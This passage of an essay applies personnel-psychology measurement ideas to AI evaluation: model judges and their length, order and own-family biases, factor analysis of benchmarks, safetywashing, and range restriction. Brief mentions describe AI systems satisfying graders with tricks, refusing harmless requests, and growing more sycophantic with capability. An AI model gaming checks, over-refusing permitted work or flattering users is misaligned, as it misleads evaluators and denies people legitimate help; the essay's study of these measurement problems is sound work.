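Other psychologists distrust ratings just as much but conclude that cognitive tests are better than they look. Cucina and Hayes compare how well four kinds of reasoning test predict ratings and how well they predict *work simulations*, in which workers carry out or talk through typical tasks of the job and an examiner scores them. These are the raw correlations:

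| Reasoning test | With supervisors' ratings | With work simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Verbal | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Non-verbal | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Logic-based | 0.17 | 0.46 |

Ratings and simulations must largely measure different things, because random error can't explain why the correlations in the table are more than twice as high for simulations as for ratings. Cucina and Hayes assume reliabilities of 0.8 for simulations and 0.6 for ratings. If both measured the same thing, this difference in reliability would make the correlations with simulations only about 1.15 times as high, or √(0.8/0.6). Ratings and simulations also correlate with each other at only 0.20.

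Part of the gap may arise because the ability test resembles the measure of performance. Some of the simulations were pencil-and-paper exercises, and people who are good at written tests will tend to do well on both. The same doubt applies to a large US Army study, because its score for soldiering proficiency included written tests of job knowledge. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.65 with that score and at 0.15 with ratings, both corrected for range restriction. Hands-on tests are better evidence because they are less like an exam. In older data that Cucina and Hayes reanalysed, cognitive ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests and at 0.27 with ratings, corrected only for error in the measures of performance.

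In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues concede that ratings may be deficient, but say that most of what psychologists know about predicting performance rests on them. They had also objected that hands-on tests show what people can do at their best rather than what they usually do. Cucina and Hayes answer that personality predicted soldiers' technical proficiency at least as well as it predicted their ratings (0.26 against 0.18), although one would expect personality to matter mainly for everyday effort.

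Cognitive tests probably predict how well people can do the core tasks of a job considerably better than they predict supervisors' ratings. This doesn't support the old figure of 0.51, which was an estimate for ratings. Employers should give more weight to the simulations if they mainly need technical skill, and to the ratings if they need cooperative staff.

### How much of a rating belongs to the worker?

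Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that researchers judge hiring tests against a standard no test could meet. They interpret statistical studies as showing that only 20 to 30 per cent of the variance in job performance ratings comes from the worker, and the rest from the rater or the combination of the two. An applicant's test score can't predict the habits of a supervisor the applicant has never met, so they propose measuring tests against a ceiling of 25 per cent of the variance.

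A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 16 per cent of the 25 per cent that can be predicted. An interview combined with tests of cognitive ability, personality and emotional intelligence accounts for 16.4 per cent of the total variance, or about two thirds of the predictable part. If that were right, new tests could add little.

Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024) reply in *Same as it ever was* that the 25 per cent ceiling is far too low. It covers only what is common to all aspects of the job and to all kinds of rater, including peers and subordinates. Supervisors also agree among themselves about things that peers don't see, and a worker may be reliably good at one part of the job and poor at another. Tests can predict these differences too. Sackett and colleagues use the same data as Foster and colleagues, but include these differences and exclude the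 variance that doesn't distinguish between workers. They arrive at a ceiling of 52.5 or 67.7 per cent, depending on what counts as error. With the higher figure, the four selection methods account for about 24 per cent of what is predictable.

Oh and Le, in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, show that dividing the squared correlation by 25 per cent is the same as applying the ordinary correction for rating error, with an assumed reliability of 0.25, and then squaring the result. A test with a raw correlation of 0.60 would then account for an impossible 144 per cent of the worker's share. Ten years earlier, LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, gave a similar warning that very low reliabilities produce suspect results when one combines several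 corrected predictors.

The replies are convincing on the number, since two supervisors could hardly agree at 0.65 if only a quarter of their ratings reflected the worker. But the predictable part of a rating isn't all performance. Foster and colleagues themselves note that if supervisors share a prejudice against some group, its effect counts towards the share of the rating attributed to the worker and also makes the supervisors agree more. Their agreement then overstates how well they measure the work.

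### What can stand in for good work by an AI model?

An AI model has no supervisor, but people can judge its work in at least six ways:

| Measure | What it leaves out | What leaks into it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | Qualities that no rule covers | Formatting, and tricks that satisfy the rules |
| Expert with a rubric | Merits and faults the rubric's author did not foresee | The expert's tastes, polished presentation |
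| Model judge | Errors the judge can't detect | Order and length of answers, resemblance to the judge's own text |
| Client acceptance | Faults that appear later | Price, deadlines, repairs by human staff |
| Usage or revenue | Quality of each result, harm to others | Marketing, default settings, leaderboard rank |
| Incident counts | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Amount of use, press attention, reporting rules |

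Automated graders can be very accurate about what they check. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares an AI agent's actions with a sequence that people have marked as correct. In a test on 450 hand-labelled runs, 99 per cent of the runs it passed were good, and it passed 95 per cent of the good ones.

Fixed rules can miss differences in the quality of an AI system's work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 852 tasks built from employees' real requests to an AI agent at a start-up. Fixed rules check that the agent delivered the right number and type of files and that the files open. A model judge then scores the quality of the content. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.96 on the rules, but the judge gave their text 0.67 and 0.81 respectively.

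The software around a model also affects its score. On a smaller set of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.62 to 0.64 with three *harnesses* (the programs that let a model use files and tools). It scored 0.46 with a fourth, which often blocked its actions, so that lower score should not be attributed to the model.

Client acceptance is the nearest equivalent of a supervisor's rating. A client who pays for a report, or a maintainer who merges AI-written code into a software project, has a stake in the result that a hired grader lacks. But clients may accept work for reasons other than its quality, and a flaw may take months to show. Acceptance may also reflect the corrections an employee made to the AI's draft before sending it.

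Usage and revenue are less direct measures of quality. They show that customers find a product worth its price, which no benchmark can show, but a mediocre model that comes free with an office package may have more users than a better one. Incident counts need to be divided by the number of uses. If one model causes ten known incidents in a million uses and another causes five in a hundred thousand, the second has half as many incidents but five times the rate. The rates are also misleading if one company looks harder for incidents than the other.

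### How well do model judges agree with people?

Many AI evaluations rely on model judges because experts are slow and expensive. Raw agreement between a judge and a person is hard to interpret, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by luck alone. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, observed agreement of 80 per cent gives a kappa of 0.6.

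Judges do best where answers are clearly right or wrong. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers to factual questions and agreed with human graders 90 to 93 per cent of the time (kappa 0.82 to 0.88).

In the largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench, where people had marked which of two chat answers was better, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. Chance agreement would have to be 69 per cent to produce the best judge's figures, whereas three labels (A, B or tie) used about equally would give about a third. Much of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people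 called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

People don't agree much on such questions either. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that in the original work on MT-Bench, two people agreed 81 per cent of the time when ties were excluded and 63 per cent when they were included. So the judges seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and they may not be able to do much better. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same 21 judges scored between 0.27 and 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another.

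Results vary more on specialist work. Patel and colleagues cite a test on 30 industrial scenarios in which a model judge reached 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, while human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82 with one another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined legal reasoning about human rights cases. Agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached 0.41 among three model judges but only 0.09 among three people. Each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.16 to 0.33. An average of three people who hardly agree is mostly noise, and even an ideal judge would not correlate strongly with it, so these low correlations are weak evidence that the judges failed.

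### Length, order and family

Early studies found that model judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in their 21 judges, where the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was at most about 0.01, but they used only one set of instructions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a length bias in three of four judges, so it is too early to call the problem solved.

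The order of the answers still affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Flash gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the test. Evaluators can cancel much of this bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to remove, and even to measure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open-weight families judge one another's answers. The obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, does not separate bias from answer quality. By that method, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge looked unbiased, but Qwen had written the best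 answers and Yi the worst.

Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62 per cent of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54 per cent from the other three. Yi's answers received 50 per cent from the Yi judge and 42 per cent from the others. All four model families scored higher with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chat leaderboard, was 1.1 points. Each judge also predicted text from its own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the own-family advantage by 61 per cent. Familiar style may explain much of the advantage, though the study can't prove it.

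Newer models show a similar bias. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly more lenient towards their own family's responses, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family preference, with estimates of at most 0.035 standard deviations. Because the bias is common, though not universal, a company comparing its own model with rivals should not use that model as the only judge.

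### Leaderboards and borrowed benchmarks

Benchmark scores contaminate adoption figures, just as test scores contaminate the ratings of a supervisor who has seen them. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins twice as many customers because it ranks higher on a leaderboard. Usage will then correlate with benchmark rank even though rank didn't predict quality. A popular model can also gain more users because developers build tools for it. Renewals are a somewhat better measure than first purchases because customers have seen the model's work by then, but switching costs also affect renewals. A cleaner test would give users both models without naming them and record which one they keep using.

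Another shortcut is to use one benchmark as the criterion for another. Patel and colleagues propose ranking AI agents by "predictive validity", which they define as the correlation between ranks on one set of tasks and ranks on tasks held back or altered. In a competition with public and hidden tasks, this correlation was 0.69 for 20 teams on planning and −0.13 for 13 teams on execution, though 13 teams are too few for the second figure to mean much. The correlation is a useful check on whether a ranking generalises to other tasks, but in personnel psychology predictive validity means how well a test predicts performance on the job. An agent can rank first on both sets of tasks and still be of little use to a maintenance engineer.

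Intelligence test scores and school grades correlate at around 0.5. Richardson and Norgate argue that this is partly because test designers chose questions with schoolwork in mind, which made the tests resemble school exams. Two AI benchmarks can likewise correlate because they share a question format, leaked answers or a model judge. If the same model judges both the predictor and the criterion, its biases raise the correlation between them.

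### When correcting for reliability misleads

Spearman's correction assumes that a judge's errors are unrelated to true performance, to the test score and to the other judge's errors. Shared bias violates this assumption because it makes the judges' errors correlate with each other and often with the test score.

In *EnterpriseClawBench*, scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on visual work such as slides and web pages correlated at 0.87. If that figure is taken as the reliability of Sonnet's scores, they appear almost free of error, and correcting for that error would raise any correlation with them by only 7 per cent. But when people scored 24 of the visual items, their scores correlated with Sonnet's at −0.26, compared with 0.79 on written work. With 24 items the margin of error is wide, from about −0.60 to 0.16, but even the upper end is very low for a judge with an apparent reliability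 of 0.87.

An invented case shows what this does to a validity coefficient. Suppose that half of the variance the two judges share reflects quality and the other half a taste for elaborate layout, which is unrelated to quality. Each half is then 0.435 of the total variance. A benchmark score correlates at 0.30 with quality and at 0.50 with layout, perhaps because a similar judge marked the benchmark. The observed and corrected correlations are

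$$r_{xy} = \sqrt{0.435}\,(0.30 + 0.50) \approx 0.53, \qquad r_c = \frac{0.53}{\sqrt{0.87}} \approx 0.57$$

The true correlation with quality is 0.30, so the correction moves the estimate further from the truth. If the benchmark score were unrelated to layout, the observed correlation would be 0.20 and the corrected one 0.21, which is too low. The judges agree equally well in both cases, so their agreement doesn't reveal whether the estimate is too high or too low.

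The correction is therefore valid only for the random part of a judge's error. Adding more judges of the same kind won't help, because averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias they share. An evaluator needs a second measure without that bias, such as blind expert scores on a sample of the work, with enough scores to estimate how closely the judge follows quality. The 24 visual items were enough to signal a problem but far too few to work out a better correction.

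## Do AI benchmarks measure many abilities or one?

A model that does well on a mathematics benchmark usually does well on coding and science benchmarks too. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

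Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. If that were also true of AI models, a table of twelve benchmark scores would hold little more information than one score, and a high coding score would be no better evidence that a model can code than a high score on another benchmark.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many scores. With a single factor, the standardised score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

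$$z_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

where $f_m$ is the model's standing on the factor and $\lambda_j$, the *loading*, is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The last term covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, including noise. If these leftovers are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. When the real correlations stray too far from such products, the analyst needs more factors.

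A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. If $p$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, this first component captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

If twelve benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81 per cent of the variance in their scores, whatever the reason for the correlations. A large first component is therefore mostly another sign that scores rise together, and isn't separate evidence for a single ability.

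Researchers have found different numbers of factors in benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 language models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor in 591 models. It accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, and they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2026), Maimon and colleagues counted eight factors in 60 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that the count depends on the rule for keeping factors as much as on the data. A strict rule, *parallel analysis*, keeps a factor only if it is larger than random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used that rule and found a single factor, accounting for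 75 per cent of the variance, in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The figures for models are higher, but this doesn't show that models have a more unified intelligence. People who take a test battery are a natural population, whereas models come in generations, each built to beat the last. A sample that spans several years therefore includes new models that are better than old ones at everything, which raises the first component's share.

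### Zhu's two tests

Zhu's own study uses data from 6 July 2026 from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that puts every model through the same tests. The data cover 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of these are *economic* benchmarks, which imitate paid work. GDPval ranks models by head-to-head judgements of their output on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test how well an AI agent serves a simulated customer within a company's rules. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction-following. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

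Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Parallel analysis kept one factor. Zhu also extracted three factors to look for further structure, and the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the *common variance*, the variance that the benchmarks share. That percentage depends on the number of factors extracted, since a single factor would account for 100 per cent by construction.

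Newer models tended to score higher on the first factor, and release date accounted for about half of the variance in those scores (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the linear trend with release date from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6 per cent. That is just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, but the 95 per cent interval, from −5.3 to 32.7, is too wide to show whether the true drop is above or below 15. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

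The 59.6 per cent figure measures only how far benchmarks agree about models released at roughly the same time, which is usually what a buyer choosing among current models wants to know. It is not a purer measure of general ability, because removing the date also removes real progress.

In the *structural test*, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor after removing the effect of date. They don't, since parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But so did a hard coding benchmark (0.82) and a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers (0.69), so it is hard to interpret this factor as specific to paid work.

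In the *predictive test*, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu fitted both methods on four fifths of the configurations and checked them on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. The average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. The typical error fell from 0.474 standard deviations with the average to 0.433 with the factors, or from 7.1 points to 6.5 on a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

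The mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but not on τ²-Bench.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. With two *tree learners*, which predict by sorting models into groups at cut-off points, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks. The squared error rose by 0.23 with one tree method and 0.18 with the other. The linear result deserves more weight, because tree learners tend to struggle with so few cases and here they also predicted worse than ridge regression from the plain average. Still, the three factors' advantage is not very secure, because it reverses with the method and Zhu's plan had not fixed the method in advance.

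The two tests can disagree because they use different criteria. One counts the second-largest dimension as a factor only if it is larger than would be expected in random data. In units of one benchmark's variance, that dimension measured 0.91 in the real scores, below the 95th percentile of 1.57 for random data with 96 rows, so it did not count. The predictive test accepts a weak second dimension if it reduces the error slightly but consistently.

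I would be a mistake to conclude that economic benchmarks measure something special.

Zhu's three factors improved the prediction of the eight other benchmarks slightly more than that of the four economic ones, by 0.048 on average. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the eleven others, which included the other three economic ones. Zhu did not test whether academic tests alone can predict the economic benchmarks, which would have required hiding all four at once.

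### Why scores rise together

Model size could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together, because larger models trained on more data tend to improve at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 groups of reasoning and language puzzles. The mean correlation between puzzle groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of the scores that could be predicted from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the groups shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.474).

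Kearns goes too far in concluding that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. Three quarters of the original correlation remained after the adjustment, and size accounted for less than half of the variance in the factor. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor split into factors with 41 and 36 per cent in a model that took size into account. But nearly the same split (41 and 37 per cent) appeared when Kearns left size out and only rescaled the scores to follow an S-curve. Besides, a larger model may be more able in general, in which case size is a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation.

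Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

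Epoch AI's data provide one piece of evidence for the contingent world. The first component captured about half of the variance, and a second, borderline component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that scored high on this second component did well at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not extend to everything else. Krakauer also reports weaker correlations between benchmarks, with the first component's share of the variance falling from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. But the later figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, which is too few to support any conclusion.

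### Do benchmarks measure what their labels say?

If the labels on benchmarks are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. Among capability benchmarks, those with different labels often agreed as strongly as those with the same label, and only summarisation was distinct from the rest.

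They found the same in answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, assuming either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The assumption of separate abilities improved the score by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. A buyer can therefore learn very little about where models will differ from the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge".

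Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed only weakly even when they had the same label. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a good score on one bias benchmark is little reason to expect a good score on another. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Either way, a customer learns little from a claim that a model "scores well on bias" unless the benchmark is named.

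How closely two benchmarks agree can depend more on how they are scored than on their subject. When Desai and colleagues analyzed reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a model judge and all others, the subject label no longer predicted agreement. Similarly, tests of gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than two tests of gender bias from different benchmarks.

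### Safety scores that follow capability

BBQ's accuracy score follows reasoning ability, and scores on another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, are related to knowledge. DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model a person's age, education, race, gender and other details and asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model scores worse the more its answers differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that scores correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and that models with better knowledge scores tended to do worse on DecodingTrust-Fair. This is probably because a model that knows more about real income inequality reproduces it in its predictions.

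Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely related to general capability. The title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Scores on benchmarks of truthfulness and alignment rose strongly with capability, while scores for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were only weakly related to it. Scores for sycophancy and the risk of helping to build weapons got worse as models became more capable.

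Users can still benefit when a safety score rises with capability, for example if a model makes fewer false statements because it knows more. But the score is then weak evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded. A better measure of that work is how far the model scores above or below others of similar capability.

A single safety score would mislead, because a model that refuses every request does perfectly on a test of refusing harmful requests but fails a test of *over-refusal*, which counts refusals of harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relation between scores on the two kinds of test. Their predictions improved by 0.062 when they treated the two as separate traits, a larger gain than for any other pair of labels. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, also correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge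 or comprehension, so safety benchmarks can measure something other than capability.

### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a published scale, which Epoch AI now computes from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

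$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 would score 82 per cent and one with a capability of 3 would score 95 per cent. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all known scores. It can then compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, through other models that share benchmarks with both. This matters because Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

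Epoch AI chose a single-number index for simplicity and acknowledges that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. For a firm that wants a coding model, the better result on SWE-bench Verified may matter more than a small difference in the index. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

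Pooling benchmarks helps with prediction. Ho and colleagues used the index to predict each model's *time horizon*, meaning how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The index had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for 18 single benchmarks. A one-unit increase in the index corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. But time horizons are themselves test results, and prediction was easier because the models spanned several years of general improvement.

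The zero point on such a scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Equal steps on the scale aren't necessarily equal gains in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

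### Do narrow abilities add anything in people?

Personnel psychologists have argued for decades over whether employers need more than a general ability score to predict job performance. Researchers in the early 1990s concluded that "not much more than *g*" (general ability) was needed, because adding verbal or numerical scores barely improved the prediction. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, object that those studies mostly used narrow abilities that correlate strongly with general ability, so these abilities had little chance of improving the prediction.

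A pooled analysis of 896 correlations included narrower abilities such as processing speed. General ability alone accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in how well people did their core tasks, and adding six narrow abilities raised this to 20 per cent. For performance in training, the figure rose from 12 to 45 per cent. General knowledge and processing speed, which are among the abilities less closely tied to general ability, contributed most.

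The size of these gains is doubtful. Nye and colleagues assembled the correlations from different studies, and the resulting formula gave general ability a large negative weight (−0.77 for core tasks). With other scores equal, an applicant with higher general ability would be predicted to perform worse. A method that handles overlapping predictors better put the weight at about zero, but general knowledge and processing speed remained useful predictors. Narrow abilities probably do improve prediction, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

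For AI models, this suggests that another reasoning benchmark will add little to a battery full of them, and that a test that correlates weakly with the rest is more likely to add something. But a weak correlation isn't enough, because a test of pure noise would have one too. Nye and colleagues could tell useful tests from noise because they had measures of job performance, whereas Zhu could only check benchmarks against other benchmarks.

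### From a general factor to real work

No measure of real work goes into the general factor, so its dominance among benchmarks doesn't show how strongly real work depends on it. Suppose that a benchmark correlates with the factor at $a = 0.9$, and that the quality of models' legal work correlates with the factor at $b = 0.5$. The correlation between the benchmark and the legal work must then lie within

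$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

which here means between 0.07 and 0.83. The midpoint of 0.45 holds if the benchmark and the work have nothing in common beyond the general factor. The correlation is higher if both also draw on legal knowledge, and lower if the benchmark rewards confident guesses that a client would punish. For most kinds of work, nobody has measured $b$ either.

How well a model's benchmark gains carry over to untested tasks depends on why scores rise together. In Epoch AI's deep world, a model that improves on the benchmarks should also improve at untested tasks. In the contingent world, it improves only where its developer has made an effort. Popular benchmarks would then overstate progress on everything else, because developers have the most reason to improve their scores on those benchmarks.

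## How does the choice of models change the correlation?

Suppose someone measured a benchmark against real work and found a correlation of 0.80. That figure would depend on the models in the sample as well as on the benchmark. If the sample ranged from small models of 2022 to the largest of 2026, almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. The same benchmark would be a worse guide for a buyer choosing among the best few models, because their scores are much closer together.

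### From 0.80 to 0.47

Personnel psychologists use the correction for range restriction to get from employees to applicants, but it also works in reverse. Let $R$ be the correlation across all models, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the buyer's group as a share of that among all models. If a straight line links scores to the quality of work, with equal scatter around it everywhere, the correlation within the group is

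$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}}$$

With $R$ = 0.80 and $u$ = 0.4, this gives 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47. The top tenth of a bell curve has 0.41 of the full spread, so a $u$ of 0.4 isn't extreme. The last column of the table applies Dunlap's rule, which is only approximate for the top slice of a bell curve.

| Spread of scores in the group, as a share of the full spread | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is the better model |
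|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 54% |

The benchmark is as accurate in the narrow group as in the others. In every row, its predictions are typically off by 0.6 of the standard deviation of quality among all models. But in the group with 0.4 of the spread, quality varies by only 0.68 of that standard deviation, so guessing the group's average quality for every model would be almost as accurate as using the benchmark.

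Adding old models has the opposite effect, called *range inflation*. If a benchmark correlates at 0.30 with useful work among current models, and adding older models makes the spread of scores four times as wide, the correlation rises to 0.78.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found this pattern when they compared benchmarks with one another. They drew groups of models either at random or from neighbouring ranks. For groups of the same size, benchmarks agreed less about neighbouring models than about randomly chosen ones, and the gap grew as the groups got smaller. They also report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

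*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. Across 12 models, ranks on the benchmark correlated at 0.92 with ranks on predicting the outcomes of real changes, and the same five models led both lists. The order within those five was less certain. A Sonnet model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on real changes, where the models from fourth to eighth place were nearly tied. Excluding two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

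### Scores that rise with the calendar

In a sample that spans several years, any two quantities that rise with release date will correlate, even if neither helps to predict the other among models released in the same month. For example, if developers wrote longer documentation every year, page counts would correlate with coding skill but would be useless for choosing between two such models.

If two quantities are related only through release date, their correlation is the product of their correlations with release date. If each correlates with release date at 0.9, they will correlate with each other at 0.81, so release date alone could account for our 0.80. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Two otherwise unrelated quantities with that strong a trend would correlate at about 0.5.

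The *partial correlation* estimates what remains after removing a linear trend with date $t$:

$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

If the benchmark and the real work both correlate with date at 0.7, a correlation of 0.80 between them falls to 0.61 after controlling for date. If both correlate with date at 0.8, it falls to 0.44, and at 0.89 it nearly disappears.

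Epoch AI warns that the choice of models affects the correlations in its comparison of benchmarks. The models with measured time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, also in the comparison, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

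Someone forecasting AI progress may want to keep the trend, because much of it is real improvement. But the benchmark then has to predict better than the release date alone, which is easy to look up. *RehearsalBench* includes similar comparisons with other easily obtained predictors. Price per output token ranked 67 per cent of model pairs correctly, and LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers, ranked 60 per cent correctly.

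### Ceilings and the straight line

Calculating 0.47 from 0.80, or the reverse, assumes a straight-line relation between scores and real work. That relation is doubtful near the top of a benchmark, where a large gain in ability may add only a point or two because scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Each of those points then represents more real improvement than a point in the middle of the scale.

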